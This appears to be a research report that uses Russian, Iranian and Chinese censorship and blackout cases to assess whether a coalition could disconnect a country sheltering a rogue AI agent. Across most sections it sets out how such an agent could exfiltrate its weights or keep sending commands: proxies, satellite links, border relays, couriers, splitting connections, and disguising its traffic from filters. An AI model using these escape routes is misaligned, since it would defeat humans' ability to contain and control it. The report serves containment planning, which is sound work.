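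New rules, in force from 1 March 2026 until 2032, strengthened Roskomnadzor's powers. If the government identifies a threat to the network's stability or security, the regulator can change how traffic flows, install filters and give binding orders to carriers and the owners of exchange points. Carriers can still complain about faulty equipment and, in extreme cases, temporarily take their traffic off the regulator's devices if they notify the regulator.

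Meanwhile, Russia was shutting down mobile internet far more often. The monitoring project Na Svyazi counted 10 shutdowns between January and April 2025, and 2,099 in July alone. In March 2026 the shutdowns reached St Petersburg and central Moscow, where they lasted nearly three weeks. Officials said they were protecting the cities against Ukrainian drones, which can use mobile networks for guidance. Card payments, bank transfers and taxi apps failed, although the government kept a list of approved Russian sites available, according to Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026). Euronews' *Russia's internet shutdowns push state firms back to landlines* (2026) reports that by October the continuing shutdowns were pushing state companies back to landlines.

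These blackouts are weak evidence about disconnection from the rest of the world, because they cut mobile internet in particular districts, sometimes varying from street to street, and left much of the fixed network running. They show that Russia can keep selected domestic services available while it blocks others. *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, raises the possibility that Moscow also wants fewer digital links abroad before a confrontation with the EU and NATO, so that retaliation would do less damage. OSW presents this as one interpretation of a confused operation, and control of the population explains most of what happened.

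### How preparation protects a haven

Both countries' preparations would weaken a disconnection imposed from outside. If foreign DNS operators stopped answering queries from Russia, Russia's own copies of the root servers could still direct users to Russian sites. Since 2015, Russian law has required companies to keep Russian citizens' personal data on servers in the country, so many services would keep their data and machines. If some carriers lost their foreign suppliers, Roskomnadzor could order the others to share their remaining capacity and reserve it for the traffic the government valued most, which might include an AI agent's.

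Moving a country's internet services home also concentrates them. In autumn 2026 Ukrainian drones struck Yandex data centres in three regions, and almost half of the company's infrastructure went down. Yandex has only six known data centres, and two of those hit housed all three of its supercomputers. Ukraine, by contrast, had moved government servers and critical data abroad after the 2022 invasion. When Russia bombed Ukrainian data centres, about 100,000 households temporarily lost internet service, a smaller effect than in Russia. A haven with a sovereign internet might likewise keep its largest machines in a few known places, but a coalition could exploit that only by force.

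Even if the haven had prepared, a coalition that controlled all its foreign links could still stop data from leaving, but it would have less leverage over the haven's government. Madory and Peter Micek of Access Now have argued that the NIN exists to make shutdowns less damaging for the authorities who order them. Such a network would also make a shutdown imposed by foreigners easier to endure, so the government would have less reason to give up the agents in exchange for reconnection. Iran's government kept its own shutdown in place for almost three months in 2026, during a war, and restored service when it chose to.

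## How much traffic gets through national firewalls and blackouts?

A national firewall that leaves the internet on can let a lot of traffic through. In China, proxy services that cost a few dollars a month often carry data across the border faster than an ordinary connection does. Far less gets through a near-total blackout. During Iran's 2026 blackouts, almost every tool people normally used to get past the censors stopped working, and the main alternative for anyone without a connection exempted from the shutdown was a smuggled satellite dish.

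### Two kinds of leak

People usually get past a filter by connecting to a proxy, a machine abroad that fetches blocked pages for them, over a connection disguised as harmless traffic. The most common kind of proxy is a virtual private network (VPN). This method fails in a blackout because the gateway discards nearly all traffic, including traffic to the proxy. Traffic then gets through only because of exemptions, mistakes or links that bypass the gateway.

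Four measures describe how much gets through:

- **User share:** the percentage of internet users who get past the blocks.
- **Success rate:** the percentage of attempts, or of tools, that work.
- **Residual traffic:** the data crossing the border, as a percentage of the normal amount.
- **Speed:** how fast a connection runs once it works.

Residual traffic is the best single measure of a blackout, but a poor measure of a filter, because most of the traffic that crosses a filtered border is permitted. The share of users who get through a filter can also differ from the share of attempts that succeed. If a filter stops 95% of attempts, most users may still get through eventually by trying again with other tools.

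### Paid routes through China's firewall

The most detailed recent measurements come from China. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (Habib, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the underground proxy services that Chinese users call airports. The researchers found 3,431 active sign-up sites, run by perhaps several hundred operators. In their survey of 1,667 people between October 2024 and January 2025, 55% used an airport, 55% used a proxy they had set up themselves, and some used both. The survey can't show what share of all Chinese users get past the firewall, because it recruited people who were already doing so.

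The team also bought subscriptions to 35 airports and tested their speed. Every hour for a week in April 2025, it downloaded a 50-megabyte file through them from rented servers in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, then downloaded the same file directly. The median speed was 132 megabits per second through an airport and 64 without one. In the slowest hour of the day, the speed was 72 through the airports and 7 over the direct connection. About 15% of the readings were below 1 megabit per second, mostly from a few bad airports. The team chose servers that responded quickly, as a customer would. It measured only downloads, whereas an AI agent copying itself out of the country would be uploading.

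Airports can be faster than a direct connection because they avoid the crowded public links at China's border. The customer connects to a machine inside China, which passes the traffic to a second machine abroad, reportedly over a private line leased from a carrier. Habib and colleagues could not observe the middle of this path, but the high speeds fit the operators' accounts. A private line between two sites doesn't have to appear in the global routing table, so carriers that rejected all of a haven's routes might leave such lines running unless they also found and ended the leases.

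The authorities regularly take down individual airports, and only 15 of the 35 seem to have been working in late August. Customers therefore keep spare subscriptions, and so many operators compete that another is usually available. Well-known tools of other kinds did worse, and only three of the eight that the team tried worked in China.

The firewall also lets some suspicious traffic through on purpose. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) describes an older finding about fully encrypted traffic, which often belongs to proxies. To limit the damage to legitimate traffic, the firewall looked for it only in certain address ranges, such as those of popular data centres, and blocked about 26% of it at random. If each connection had a 26% chance of being blocked, a user who made ten would have a 95% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.74¹⁰). After a detection, the firewall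 also interfered with further connections between that user and that proxy. A single proxy was therefore unreliable even though most attempts succeeded, and users who could switch among many proxies had a large advantage.

### Iran and Russia with the internet on

Most Iranians use VPNs to get past the national filter. O'Neil, in a paper for the American Foreign Policy Council, cites a 2025 survey in which 81% of Iranians relied on them. An industry association's report, cited in *The price of access*, gives a figure of about 82% of users. Neither figure measures how often the VPNs work.

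The free circumvention tool Psiphon had more than 9.5 million users in Iran on 30 January 2026, over a tenth of the population, according to its maker's *To Russians with Love* (2026). Psiphon calls that day the peak of the restrictions, but by then the January blackout had given way to heavy filtering. Around half the traffic passed through the phones and home connections of volunteers abroad, about 200,000 of whom had signed up within two weeks. The broadcaster Iran International reports that each volunteer can connect roughly 25 people at low speed, so 200,000 volunteers could connect about 5 million. That is consistent with the War on the Rocks figure of more than 5 million Iranian users on the volunteer network on 27 February.

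Yet Aceto and colleagues report that Psiphon was blocked in tests inside Iran after the January shutdown. Both findings could be right, because Psiphon switches among several connection methods and so may fail a standard test but still connect for many of its users. A coalition that judged its own filter by standard tests of known tools could wrongly conclude that it had blocked a tool that still worked.

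Filters also change quickly. Anonymous, Niere and colleagues were measuring Iran's censorship when the June 2025 shutdown began (*Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown*, 2026). They found that Iran started blocking QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic, before the shutdown and kept blocking it afterwards, but blocked one form of DNS only briefly beforehand. The circumvention project Lantern, summarising Miaan Group's *Iran's 'Stealth Blackout'* (2025), says that tools able to switch protocols kept about 33% of their normal user capacity during that shutdown, while most single-protocol tools became nearly useless. The country's total traffic fell by at least 90%, so the adaptable tools suffered much less than the network as a whole.

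By June 2026, after the longer blackout, Iran's filter seems to have become harder to get past. The conflict monitor ACLED found in *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) that the VPNs many Iranians had relied on were no longer effective or affordable. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reports that Instagram and TikTok remained very hard to reach even with a VPN. Neither source gives a success rate.

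There is no comparable recent measurement for Russia. OSW's *Wielki rosyjski firewall* (2025), a Polish report on Russian censorship, describes increasingly effective blocking since 2022 and cites 2023 estimates that independent media regularly reached 6–9% of Russian adults. Those estimates measure audience size, so they are weak evidence of how many people could get past the blocks if they wanted to. Nobody published how many people's VPNs kept working during the regional test of December 2024, or at what speed.

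### What crossed the border during Iran's blackouts

Estimates of how much remained during the second blackout, which began on 28 February 2026, range from less than 0.1% to about 4%, partly because they count different things.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Traffic from Iran to the many websites that use its network | Below 0.1% of the earlier maximum |
| NetBlocks | Overall connectivity, from several kinds of signal | About 4% on 28 February, then about 1% for weeks |
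| Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka | Announced prefixes where a test address answered, in April | About 2% |

Aceto and colleagues collected the Cloudflare figure and the first NetBlocks figure, and SBS (2026) reports the later one. For the April figure, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka probed one address in every announced Iranian prefix from Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York. The probes got no reply in 96.9% of the prefixes. The results give only a lower bound on reachability, because a working machine may not answer unsolicited probes. None of these measures includes satellite traffic, so total traffic was higher.

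Most circumvention tools, including the volunteer networks, failed because the gateway passed only approved traffic. Aceto and colleagues conclude that such an allow-list defeats virtually every technique that depends on the ordinary local connection. On 22 January, while most of the foreign internet was still inaccessible, Psiphon's volunteer relays logged 2.8 million connection attempts, more than half from Iran. But a live count reported by Iran International around that time showed only a little over 40,000 Iranians connected at once. Use of Snowflake, a similar volunteer system for the Tor network, surged as the January blackout ended, returned to its earlier level during February, and changed again when the next shutdown began, according to Snowflake Daily Operations (2026). The volunteers had spare capacity throughout, but most Iranians had no connection through which to reach it.

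A few methods still worked. In January, users told Filterwatch that some proxy settings had minor success, though results varied from person to person. Another summary by Lantern says that on 28 February, members of an online forum found only one working method, which hid data inside DNS queries. Whether it worked depended on the internet provider. The summary doesn't give the method's speed, but it is generally slow because each query holds very little data. The summary's technical claims are uncertain because it also says that Iran withdrew its routes that day, which the routing data contradict.

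Access also became very expensive. In May, Filterwatch (2026) described people paying exorbitant prices for unstable VPNs. One user quoted in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) remembered switching on the VPN for a minute at a time to make five gigabytes last, and sometimes going four or five days without internet to save for the next purchase. A one-terabyte file would use up 200 such allowances. Almost no Iranian household could afford that, but an organisation with money could, if sellers had enough capacity and the connections stayed up. According to Filterwatch's (2026) account of the second half of March, the government was by then concentrating on closing the remaining gaps.

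### Smuggled satellite terminals

A satellite dish bypasses the border network, but nobody has an exact count of the Starlink terminals in Iran. Aceto and colleagues cite a news report that civil rights groups had helped smuggle in about 50,000 since the protests of 2022. O'Neil uses the same number and estimates that the terminals connected about 100,000 people, roughly one Iranian in 900. War on the Rocks gives 50,000 as the low end of published estimates. According to the blog of the VPN seller Mysterium VPN, a volunteer for one sales channel said it had sold about 5,000 terminals in two and a half years, which makes a total in the tens of thousands plausible.

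Many more people probably benefited indirectly. Filterwatch reports that volunteers connected thousands of people during the January shutdown by sharing their terminals. Starlink also made its service in Iran free from 13 January.

The government responded with jamming, which was heavy from about 11 January. Terminals in some areas lost up to 80% of their packets at times, while those elsewhere worked almost normally. If a link loses 80% of its packets at random, each packet needs five attempts on average. Video calls would be impossible and ordinary software would slow down drastically, but a program that kept resending lost packets could still transfer a file. The police also searched for terminals. Mysterium VPN cites a digital rights group's estimate of at least 100 arrests for possession, and says smugglers warned users that officers were hunting for the dishes' radio signals. The company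 sells a product that benefits from such fears, but arrests did take place, since state-affiliated media reported some of them.

Iranian officials disagree about how well this worked. In October, Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, head of the National Cyberspace Center, said that Iran had disabled Starlink terminals in January in a completely successful operation, according to InternetUA's *Іран заявив про виведення з ладу терміналів Starlink під час протестів* (2026). Days earlier, a deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, had warned that if Starlink spread widely, the government could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity. Digital Impact Lab reads Hakami's warning as an attempt to discourage buyers, and notes that terminals on batteries or generators might stay online anyway. The reports of shared terminals and of good service outside the jammed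 areas suggest that Aghamiri exaggerated.

### When a satellite operator refuses service

Iran's government wanted to shut off satellite dishes that the operator wanted to keep running. A haven's government might welcome the dishes, so there would be no jamming or police raids, and a coalition trying to isolate the haven would depend on the operator to refuse service.

A satellite operator can cut off service without sending anybody to the haven. A low-orbit network has to know roughly where a dish is to serve it, so the operator can switch off individual customers or everyone in a given area. A Reuters investigation reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk had ordered Starlink service shut down while Ukraine was retaking territory from Russia. Aceto and colleagues cite the case as a warning about relying on a single company, but it is encouraging for a coalition because it suggests that one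 executive's order can disconnect even a friendly army. However, the reported shutdown covered part of one country during a military operation, so it is weak evidence of whether an operator could keep a whole country offline for months, when users would have time to look for another supplier.

Refusing satellite service to a haven works best when the company has no serious rival. Aceto and colleagues describe Starlink's position in Iran as a monopoly, but a haven could have other options. China is building low-orbit constellations, and many companies sell slower service through older satellites in high orbits. Afghan networks already had several satellite suppliers in 2012. If Starlink refused service and a Chinese operator did not, a data centre in the haven would need only one or a few new dishes, though ordinary users might wait months for enough of them.

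An operator also cannot be sure who is using a dish it still serves. A dish in a neighbouring country might relay traffic from the haven over a short radio or fibre link, and the operator would see what looked like a busy customer in that country. A coalition could ask for service to stop near the border as well, but the neighbour's own citizens there would lose their connections.

Dishes may eventually become less important because Starlink has begun connecting ordinary mobile phones directly to satellites, although Aceto and colleagues found no reports of anyone using this service in Iran during the January blackout. Phones are easier to hide than dishes, which is important for Iranian protesters but would hardly matter to an AI agent whose hosts had no objection to dishes.

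### Phones, radio and hard drives

Mobile signals cross borders, so a phone near the border may be able to use a tower in the next country. Too few people live close enough for this to keep a whole population online, but a machine running the AI could be moved there or linked to a relay at the border. The neighbouring government could have its mobile companies reduce the signal or refuse unfamiliar customers. If it didn't, the coalition would face the same problem as with a neutral carrier.

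Landline telephones are much slower. DW reports that they were sometimes the only means of communication left to Iranians, and that callers had to enter a code before the call connected, which led to suspicions of monitoring. Dial-up modems reached at most 56 kilobits per second. At that speed, a one-terabyte file would take more than four years to send, but a page of text would take less than a second. Long-distance radio can cross oceans, as Germany's transmissions did after Britain cut German cables, but it is usually fast enough only for messages, not for AI models.

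During the January blackout, some Iranians turned to apps that pass messages from phone to phone by Bluetooth. One of them, Noghteha, had over 72,000 downloads between 8 and 10 January. Bluetooth has a short range, so these apps mainly help people communicate within a country, and a message crosses the border only if somebody carries a phone across. Uganda's government said it had blocked a similar app during a shutdown there in January, but nobody has independently confirmed this.

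Data carried by hand arrives slowly, but the amount is almost unlimited. A pocket-sized drive can hold a one-terabyte model. A car that takes ten hours to carry ten 20-terabyte drives to a connected city abroad moves data at an average of about 44 gigabits per second, more than 300 times the speed at the median Chinese airport. Network controls do not affect this traffic. Stopping it would require border guards to search people and lorries for objects as small as a fingernail, and the haven's government would have no reason to help.

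A courier can carry a copy of an agent out of the country on a drive, but this doesn't give the agent a live connection for holding conversations or breaking into computers abroad. The courier has to be willing, or unaware of what is on the drive, and someone at the destination has to load the data onto a suitable machine. These requirements are real obstacles for an agent with no human helpers, but a sympathetic government could easily meet them.

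### An adversary with money and a tolerant host

Most of these figures are for ordinary people whose government is trying to stop them. Some of the Chinese airport customers whom Habib and colleagues surveyed worried that the police would trace their payments, since airports usually take Alipay or WeChat Pay. Others struggled to configure the software or thought a few dollars a month was too much. An AI agent with an income and technical skill would have few of these difficulties, and its host government might remove the rest.

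Prices in China suggest that a rogue AI would need little money to get traffic through a national firewall. The median airport plan costs $16 per terabyte. One respondent paid several thousand dollars a month to lease a direct fibre link from China to Hong Kong, which a small business could afford. Thirteen of the 15 airports still under test in August could reach ChatGPT, so even an agent that relied on a model hosted abroad might keep its access despite a filter like China's.

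Unlike the Chinese government, the coalition could act against the foreign end of a proxy. Habib and colleagues traced the airports' exits to 76 countries, most commonly Hong Kong, the United States, Japan, Taiwan and Singapore. The coalition could shut down the machines in its members' territory, but an agent could then rent others elsewhere. If the coalition left the haven's internet on and tried only to filter it, the Chinese figures would probably understate the leak, because the haven's state carrier could openly help the agent instead of hunting for its proxies.

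A near-total blackout would be a much bigger obstacle. The proxies that 9.5 million Iranians used in late January were of little use without a connection, and money could buy only a limited amount of the remaining access. Iran's government gave favoured users fast lines, but in an imposed disconnection, the haven could do so only if the coalition had left a line open, deliberately or by mistake. Otherwise, the agent would have to rely on satellite operators outside the coalition, relays across an uncooperative neighbour's border, and couriers.

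Even if 99.9% of a country's people cannot get online, an AI agent needs only one working connection. Unlike a household, it can try every possible route day and night for as long as its servers run. Iran did not close every link, even though it controlled its internet gateway, police and airwaves.

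## Could slowing or filtering traffic replace full disconnection?

Slowing a haven's traffic could delay the copying of a large AI model by months or years, but it would barely hinder an agent that only needs to send instructions, make payments or break into computers abroad. An allow-list could stop more of this activity, but it would also cut off most of the population. With either measure, a coalition would still need the cooperation of nearly every carrier that connects the haven.

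### Five partial measures

The table lists the measures roughly from mildest to most severe, although a very tight speed limit can do more harm than a generous allow-list.

| Measure | How it works | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Block-list of addresses | Discards packets to or from listed addresses | Ordinary routers |
| Protocol filtering | Discards traffic in a particular format | Devices that inspect packets |
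| Throttling | Holds traffic below a set speed | Ordinary routers for all traffic, inspection devices for chosen services |
| Data cap per connection | Passes the first few kilobytes of each connection, then stops it | Devices that keep count for every connection |
| Allow-list | Discards everything except approved traffic | Ordinary routers for addresses, inspection devices for site names, subscriber records for people |

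Protocol filtering blocks traffic by recognizing its format. In late February 2022, Russia's filters began to drop QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic. Heitmann (2026) found that the filters detected a first packet of at least 1,001 bytes containing the QUIC version number, then blocked that connection for seven minutes. QUIC traffic from Russia to Cloudflare fell 46% within days. Browsers switch to an older protocol when QUIC fails, and an agent could do the same. A leaked Iranian government document, described in ASL19's *From Blackout to Whitelist*, recommends a broader measure for use during a crisis, which is to suspend the whole family of protocols that includes QUIC.

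Inspection devices can be cheap. *How Russia's online censorship could jeopardize internet freedom worldwide* (University of Michigan, 2019) reported that the boxes Russian providers were installing cost a few thousand dollars each. A large carrier's international links would probably need more powerful machines. *TSPU* (Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues, 2022) identified more than a million Russian addresses behind such boxes, across 650 networks. Most of the boxes were close to users, so they could inspect domestic traffic as well.

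The haven's government could filter traffic at one gateway, but a coalition could not install anything inside the haven. It would have to filter at every foreign network that exchanges traffic with the haven, the same networks it would need for a full disconnection. Carriers might agree to filtering more readily than to disconnection, since they could keep their customers. But each would need suitable equipment and the same filtering list, and a filter on one link may capture only one side of an exchange if the replies return through another carrier.

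### How well do separate networks enforce one block-list?

Since March 2022 the European Union has required member states to have their internet providers block a common list of Russian state media. *Holding the line* (2025), from the extremism and disinformation research group ISD, tested 58 domain names at the three largest providers in each of six countries. Only 247 of the 1,044 tests found a block. Slovakia's providers blocked none of the sites, and a national law that allowed temporary blocking had expired in 2022.

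One reason was that the EU named the banned outlets but did not list all their domain names. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (Kristoff, Müller and colleagues, 2024) found similar gaps in 2022 and 2023. The broadcaster RT opened mirror sites under new names, and Austrian providers blocked some Spanish-language mirrors that providers in Spain left open. Most providers that blocked sites gave false DNS answers, which users could avoid by switching to another DNS service. Blocking by IP address was the most thorough method but the rarest, possibly because many sites share an address.

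A coalition could filter at the carriers that connect the haven instead of at every household's provider, so it would have fewer companies to instruct. It would also have a more urgent reason to check that they complied. But more than three-quarters of the tests found no block in the EU, even though the governments there had agreed on the policy and had authority over their own providers. A coalition that included reluctant governments could do worse.

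### How long a transfer takes

A file's transfer time is its size in bits divided by the connection's speed. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, and a 10-kilobyte command is 80,000 bits.

| Speed | One terabyte of model weights | A 10-kilobyte command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 0.08 seconds |
| 140 kilobits per second | 1.8 years | 0.6 seconds |
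| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 8 seconds |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The time needed to transfer them is proportional to their file size. Sending 100 gigabytes of weights at 1 megabit per second would take about nine days.

Ten kilobytes holds several pages of text, enough for instructions to a copy of the AI abroad, a payment order, or commands to a hacked computer. A slow connection would delay the theft of a large database but not its deletion. An agent that relied on a model hosted abroad could also keep working at low speeds, because text prompts and replies use little data.

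These times assume that the limit covers everything the agent sends. If it applied to each connection separately, an agent could open a thousand connections at 140 kilobits per second and move the terabyte in about 16 hours. A limit on the country's total traffic would prevent this, but an agent might use all of the remaining capacity. To guarantee a delay of 93 days, the coalition would have to limit the entire country to 1 megabit per second, which would amount to a blackout.

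The coalition could instead limit the traffic for each internet address, with the tightest limits on data centres. This would work better against an agent that had no help inside the haven, because a sympathetic government could spread the agent's traffic over thousands of household addresses.

### Russia's throttling of Twitter and Cloudflare

Throttling can apply to all traffic or only to chosen services. Iran slowed connections generally before its presidential election in June 2013, according to *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025). Russia was the first country to slow one service nationwide, when it throttled Twitter on 10 March 2021 because the company had not removed posts the government wanted gone.

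To work out how Russia slowed Twitter, Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2021), in *Throttling Twitter*, recorded a normal visit to the site and replayed it from connections inside Russia to their own server. An encrypted connection usually begins with a readable message that names the site. When that message contained a Twitter name, the throttling devices dropped packets in both directions to hold the connection to 130–150 kilobits per second. A photo would load slowly at that speed, but a 10-kilobyte command would get through in under a second.

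The devices also slowed sites unrelated to Twitter. Russia had set them to slow any domain containing "t.co", Twitter's address for shortened links, and those letters also occur in reddit.com and microsoft.com. Correcting the rule took more than 24 hours. The Kremlin's website and the regulator's own site also had trouble, according to Global Voices' *Russian internet regulator Roskomnadzor throttles Twitter loading speeds* (2021). Officials blamed a fault at Rostelecom. Neither site's address contains "t.co", so the matching mistake cannot explain their trouble, though the new devices may have failed in some other way.

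Users could escape the slowdown by using a VPN or by splitting the first message so that the device could not read the name. The slowdown also affected only connections that started inside Russia. If a coalition copied that design, an agent could avoid the limit by having a machine abroad open the connection.

The throttling worked as a way to pressure Twitter, which removed 91% of the posts in question, and Russia lifted the limit on fixed lines in May. But Twitter risked losing Russian users, and a rogue agent would have no similar reason to give in. When Russia wanted to keep people off Twitter altogether in 2022, it throttled the site from 26 February and was blocking it by 4 March, according to OONI's *New blocks emerge in Russia amid war in Ukraine* (2022).

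In June 2025 Russia tried capping how much data users could load from some websites. *Russian Internet users are unable to access the open Internet* (Tremante and Starzak, 2025), a post on Cloudflare's blog, reports that from 9 June, Russian users could load only the first 16 kilobytes of anything on a site that uses Cloudflare. Mediazona's *The 16‑kilobyte curtain* (2025) reports that very simple pages still worked, but modern ones broke. Traffic from Russia to Cloudflare fell by half between 13 and 15 June. Similar limits affected the hosting companies Hetzner and DigitalOcean, where many Russians run private VPN servers, and experts thought those servers were one of the targets.

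A cap like this works poorly against a program. The 10-kilobyte command fits within it, and an agent could split a terabyte into 62.5 million pieces of 16 kilobytes and send each over a new connection. At a thousand connections a second, that would take about 17 hours, unless the filter also limited how often one address could connect. Russia's cap limited users' downloads, so a coalition worried about escaping models would have to cap uploads.

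Russia's filters mainly affected households. In their 2022 measurements, Xue and colleagues found heavy censorship on three home connections but little or none on servers rented in Russian data centres. The Russian cases are therefore good evidence of how filters affect ordinary users, but they barely test filtering in data centres, where an agent is most likely to run.

### Allow-lists in Iran and Russia

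Iran's 2026 allow-lists approved both services and people. ASL19 explains that the state can recognise approved people by using one database that links SIM cards to national identity numbers and another that registers devices. A coalition would have neither database and would see only IP addresses, and a mobile operator can put thousands of customers behind the same IP address.

Even with those records, Iran's system had openings that users were not supposed to find. Filterwatch describes unfiltered data packages that customers of the mobile operator MCCI could buy by dialling a code, and that reportedly worked during blackouts. VPN developers found the codes by checking which parts of the network still worked, and an AI agent could do the same.

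Price would have been a minor obstacle for anyone who qualified for official access. An early version of Internet Pro, the paid service for approved businesses, charged about 5 US cents per gigabyte for ordinary foreign traffic, or $50 per terabyte. The scheme began with only 500 users, and buyers had to prove their identity and hold a business licence. Those checks could keep out an AI agent acting alone, but not one with a licensed company's help.

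Since autumn 2025, Russia has had an allow-list of sites that must stay available when the government shuts down mobile internet. By August 2026 such lists were in use in 77 regions and covered government sites, payment services, online shops and state media, according to The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026). That month the digital ministry asked hosting and content-delivery companies to move approved sites into separate blocks of addresses, an idea that Russia's security service, the FSB, had already endorsed.

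The letter responded to banned content and VPN services getting through on approved addresses. Customers of a hosting company often share one address, so approving it for a shop also lets through the other sites that use it. Giving approved sites separate blocks of addresses would fix this, and *Минцифры предложило выделить IP-адреса белого списка для борьбы с VPN* (Шафирко, 2026) reports that the largest hosting companies thought it was feasible.

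But a site can also change after it is approved. A source quoted in Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) described customers who register as an online shop, pass the check and later set up a VPN. Moving the shop to a new address does not prevent this. CNews' *Власти разрабатывают единые понятные правила, по которым сайты попадут в «белый список»* (2026) reported that in October, about a year after the first lists, the ministry was still drafting uniform rules for adding sites to them.

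### Exemptions for hospitals, aid and banks

A coalition might want to cut off a haven but keep its hospitals, aid agencies and banks online. Indian-administered Kashmir shows that such an exemption can fail the people it is meant to help. India shut down the internet there in August 2019. In January 2020 it restored slow 2G mobile service, but only for an approved list that grew to 301 entries.

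Lakshané and Waghre (2020), in *Analysis of URLs Whitelisted in Jammu and Kashmir*, tested the entries under the list's restrictions. Only 126 were at all usable, and 68 of those lacked important features. Customers could reach the log-in pages of two of the 15 banking sites. ICICI Bank's main site was on the list, but customers log in at a different address that was not. None of the webmail services worked. A typical web page makes about 70 requests, many to other companies' servers, so approving the name in the address bar is rarely enough.

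A coalition could keep a hospital's software working by approving all the other servers it needs. Some of those servers would probably belong to large cloud companies whose addresses serve thousands of unrelated customers, and an AI agent could rent space at the same addresses. The Kashmir list was too narrow to be useful, while Russia's let through services that the government wanted to block. A list for a haven could easily have both faults.

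The safest exemption would apply only to specific pairs of endpoints, such as one hospital's server and one laboratory abroad, and give each pair a daily data allowance. At one gigabyte a day, one hospital's line would take 1,000 days to carry a terabyte, but a hundred such lines together would take ten. The allowance would also hurt patients, since one detailed scan can be hundreds of megabytes.

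Small messages are harder to prevent. Any approved service that stores or forwards what users write, such as email, shared documents or appointment systems, could relay them. The laboratory abroad could check that it received only test results in a fixed format, which would leave less room for hidden messages. This check would work less well if the haven's government wanted to help the agent, because outsiders can see only the hospital's network address, not who is using it. An aid agency that brought its own equipment and staff would be easier to trust.

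Banking is the most difficult case, because an agent with a bank account could pay to rent servers abroad without having to turn the bank into a relay. Foreign banks could accept only certain payments, such as those for imported medicine or aid workers' salaries, but most families would then be unable to receive money from relatives abroad.

Companies may also refuse traffic that the coalition has exempted. Kristoff and colleagues note that firms often do more than sanctions require, and sometimes continue after the sanctions end. When Germany's regulator took two sites off its block-list, some providers kept blocking them for months. A hospital might therefore be exempt and still find that its foreign software supplier had closed its account.

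### Telling an agent's traffic from a person's

A filter that stopped only rogue agents would make most of these compromises unnecessary, but it would have to distinguish an agent's traffic from everyone else's. The Russian devices react to site names, addresses and protocols, none of which identifies the sender. If an agent and a doctor log in to the same email service with the same browser, their connections look nearly identical from outside, and encryption hides what they write.

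A filter could look for behaviour that might indicate a rogue agent, such as working through the night, opening connections faster than a person could, or uploading hundreds of gigabytes from a data centre. But backup programs do all of these things too. Many people also use AI agents for ordinary work, so evidence that a program is sending the traffic would not show that it is outside human control. An agent that knew about the filter could slow down, operate only during office hours and send less data.

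Filters work best against a circumvention method that many people share. The Anti-Corruption Foundation (ACF), set up by the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny, reports that Russian censors usually identify a method once it becomes uniform, visible and widely reused. If thousands of copies of an agent used the same unusual program to communicate, a coalition that captured one copy might learn to recognise the others. But agents that can write software could give each copy a different program.

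An agent can keep trying, so even a filter that blocked 99% of its connections at random would leave a 63% chance of a command getting through in 100 attempts. But copying a large model takes a long connection or many short ones, which gives a filter far more chances to detect the transfer.

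## How can outsiders tell whether a country is really offline?

Outsiders can usually tell within hours that most people in a country have lost the internet, because several kinds of measurement drop at about the same time. But they can't confirm from abroad that every link is cut, because each method samples only particular addresses or traffic, and an AI agent needs only one connection that the samples miss.

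### What each signal measures

Route announcements are the easiest signal to collect. Projects such as RIPE NCC's Routing Information Service (RIPE RIS) record the announcements that cooperating networks around the world receive. The outage monitor IODA compares new routing data every five minutes. CAIDA's *Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA)* puts the number of observation points at about 500. If a country withdraws its routes, the change is visible almost at once. But routing data don't show whether packets arrive, and a withdrawn route can have a local cause. For example, from 11 January 2026 the Iranian state company Pars Oil & Gas withdrew its own routes at about 5 pm each day and restored them at about 8 am, according to Madory.

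Active probes test whether packets get through. IODA sends them to about 4.2 million blocks of 256 addresses worldwide, at least once every ten minutes. A reply is good evidence of a working path in both directions, but a missing reply is ambiguous, because the address may be unused or the machine may ignore unexpected packets. *Improving the Optics of Active Outage Detection (extended)* (Baltra and Heidemann, 2019) notes that such probing is accurate for most of the internet but inaccurate for sparsely occupied blocks.

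A probe also tests only the path from its own location. Iran blocked traffic at its own gateway, so probes from every continent failed. If a coalition imposed the disconnection, a probe from Frankfurt might fail only because German carriers were discarding the haven's packets, while a probe from a neutral neighbour got through. The coalition would therefore need probes in the countries that had refused to join it.

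A network telescope is a large block of unused addresses. Any packet that arrives there is unsolicited, and often comes from an infected machine contacting addresses at random. IODA counts the different addresses that send these packets each minute, which shows whether traffic is leaving a country even if nothing can get back in. On the 59th day of Iran's second 2026 shutdown, IODA reported that replies to its probes were still at about 3%, but unsolicited traffic had risen slightly, partly on the mobile network Irancell. IODA linked the rise to Internet Pro, the paid tier for approved users. A well-maintained server running an AI agent would probably not send this kind of traffic.

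Large content networks can measure ordinary traffic, and Cloudflare publishes national figures through Cloudflare Radar. Belson (2026), in *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown*, reports that on 9 January, the day after the first 2026 shutdown began, traffic from Iran was below 0.01% of its earlier peak. Cloudflare can count only traffic to its own services and its customers' sites, and someone in Iran using a VPN server in Germany looks like a visitor from Germany.

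Traffic may also fall because people have given up trying to connect. Aceto and colleagues found that human visits from Iran to Cloudflare had dropped to about 35% of their maximum by 4 January, four days before the shutdown, while the share from automated programs rose. They attribute this to unreliable connections, which frustrate people but hardly affect software. An AI agent would presumably keep trying, as other software does.

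Internet-wide scans look for individual machines. The company Censys contacts addresses across the internet every day and records which services answer, such as websites or remote log-ins. Its data are more detailed than a simple probe's, but a machine can stay on its list for up to 72 hours after it stops responding.

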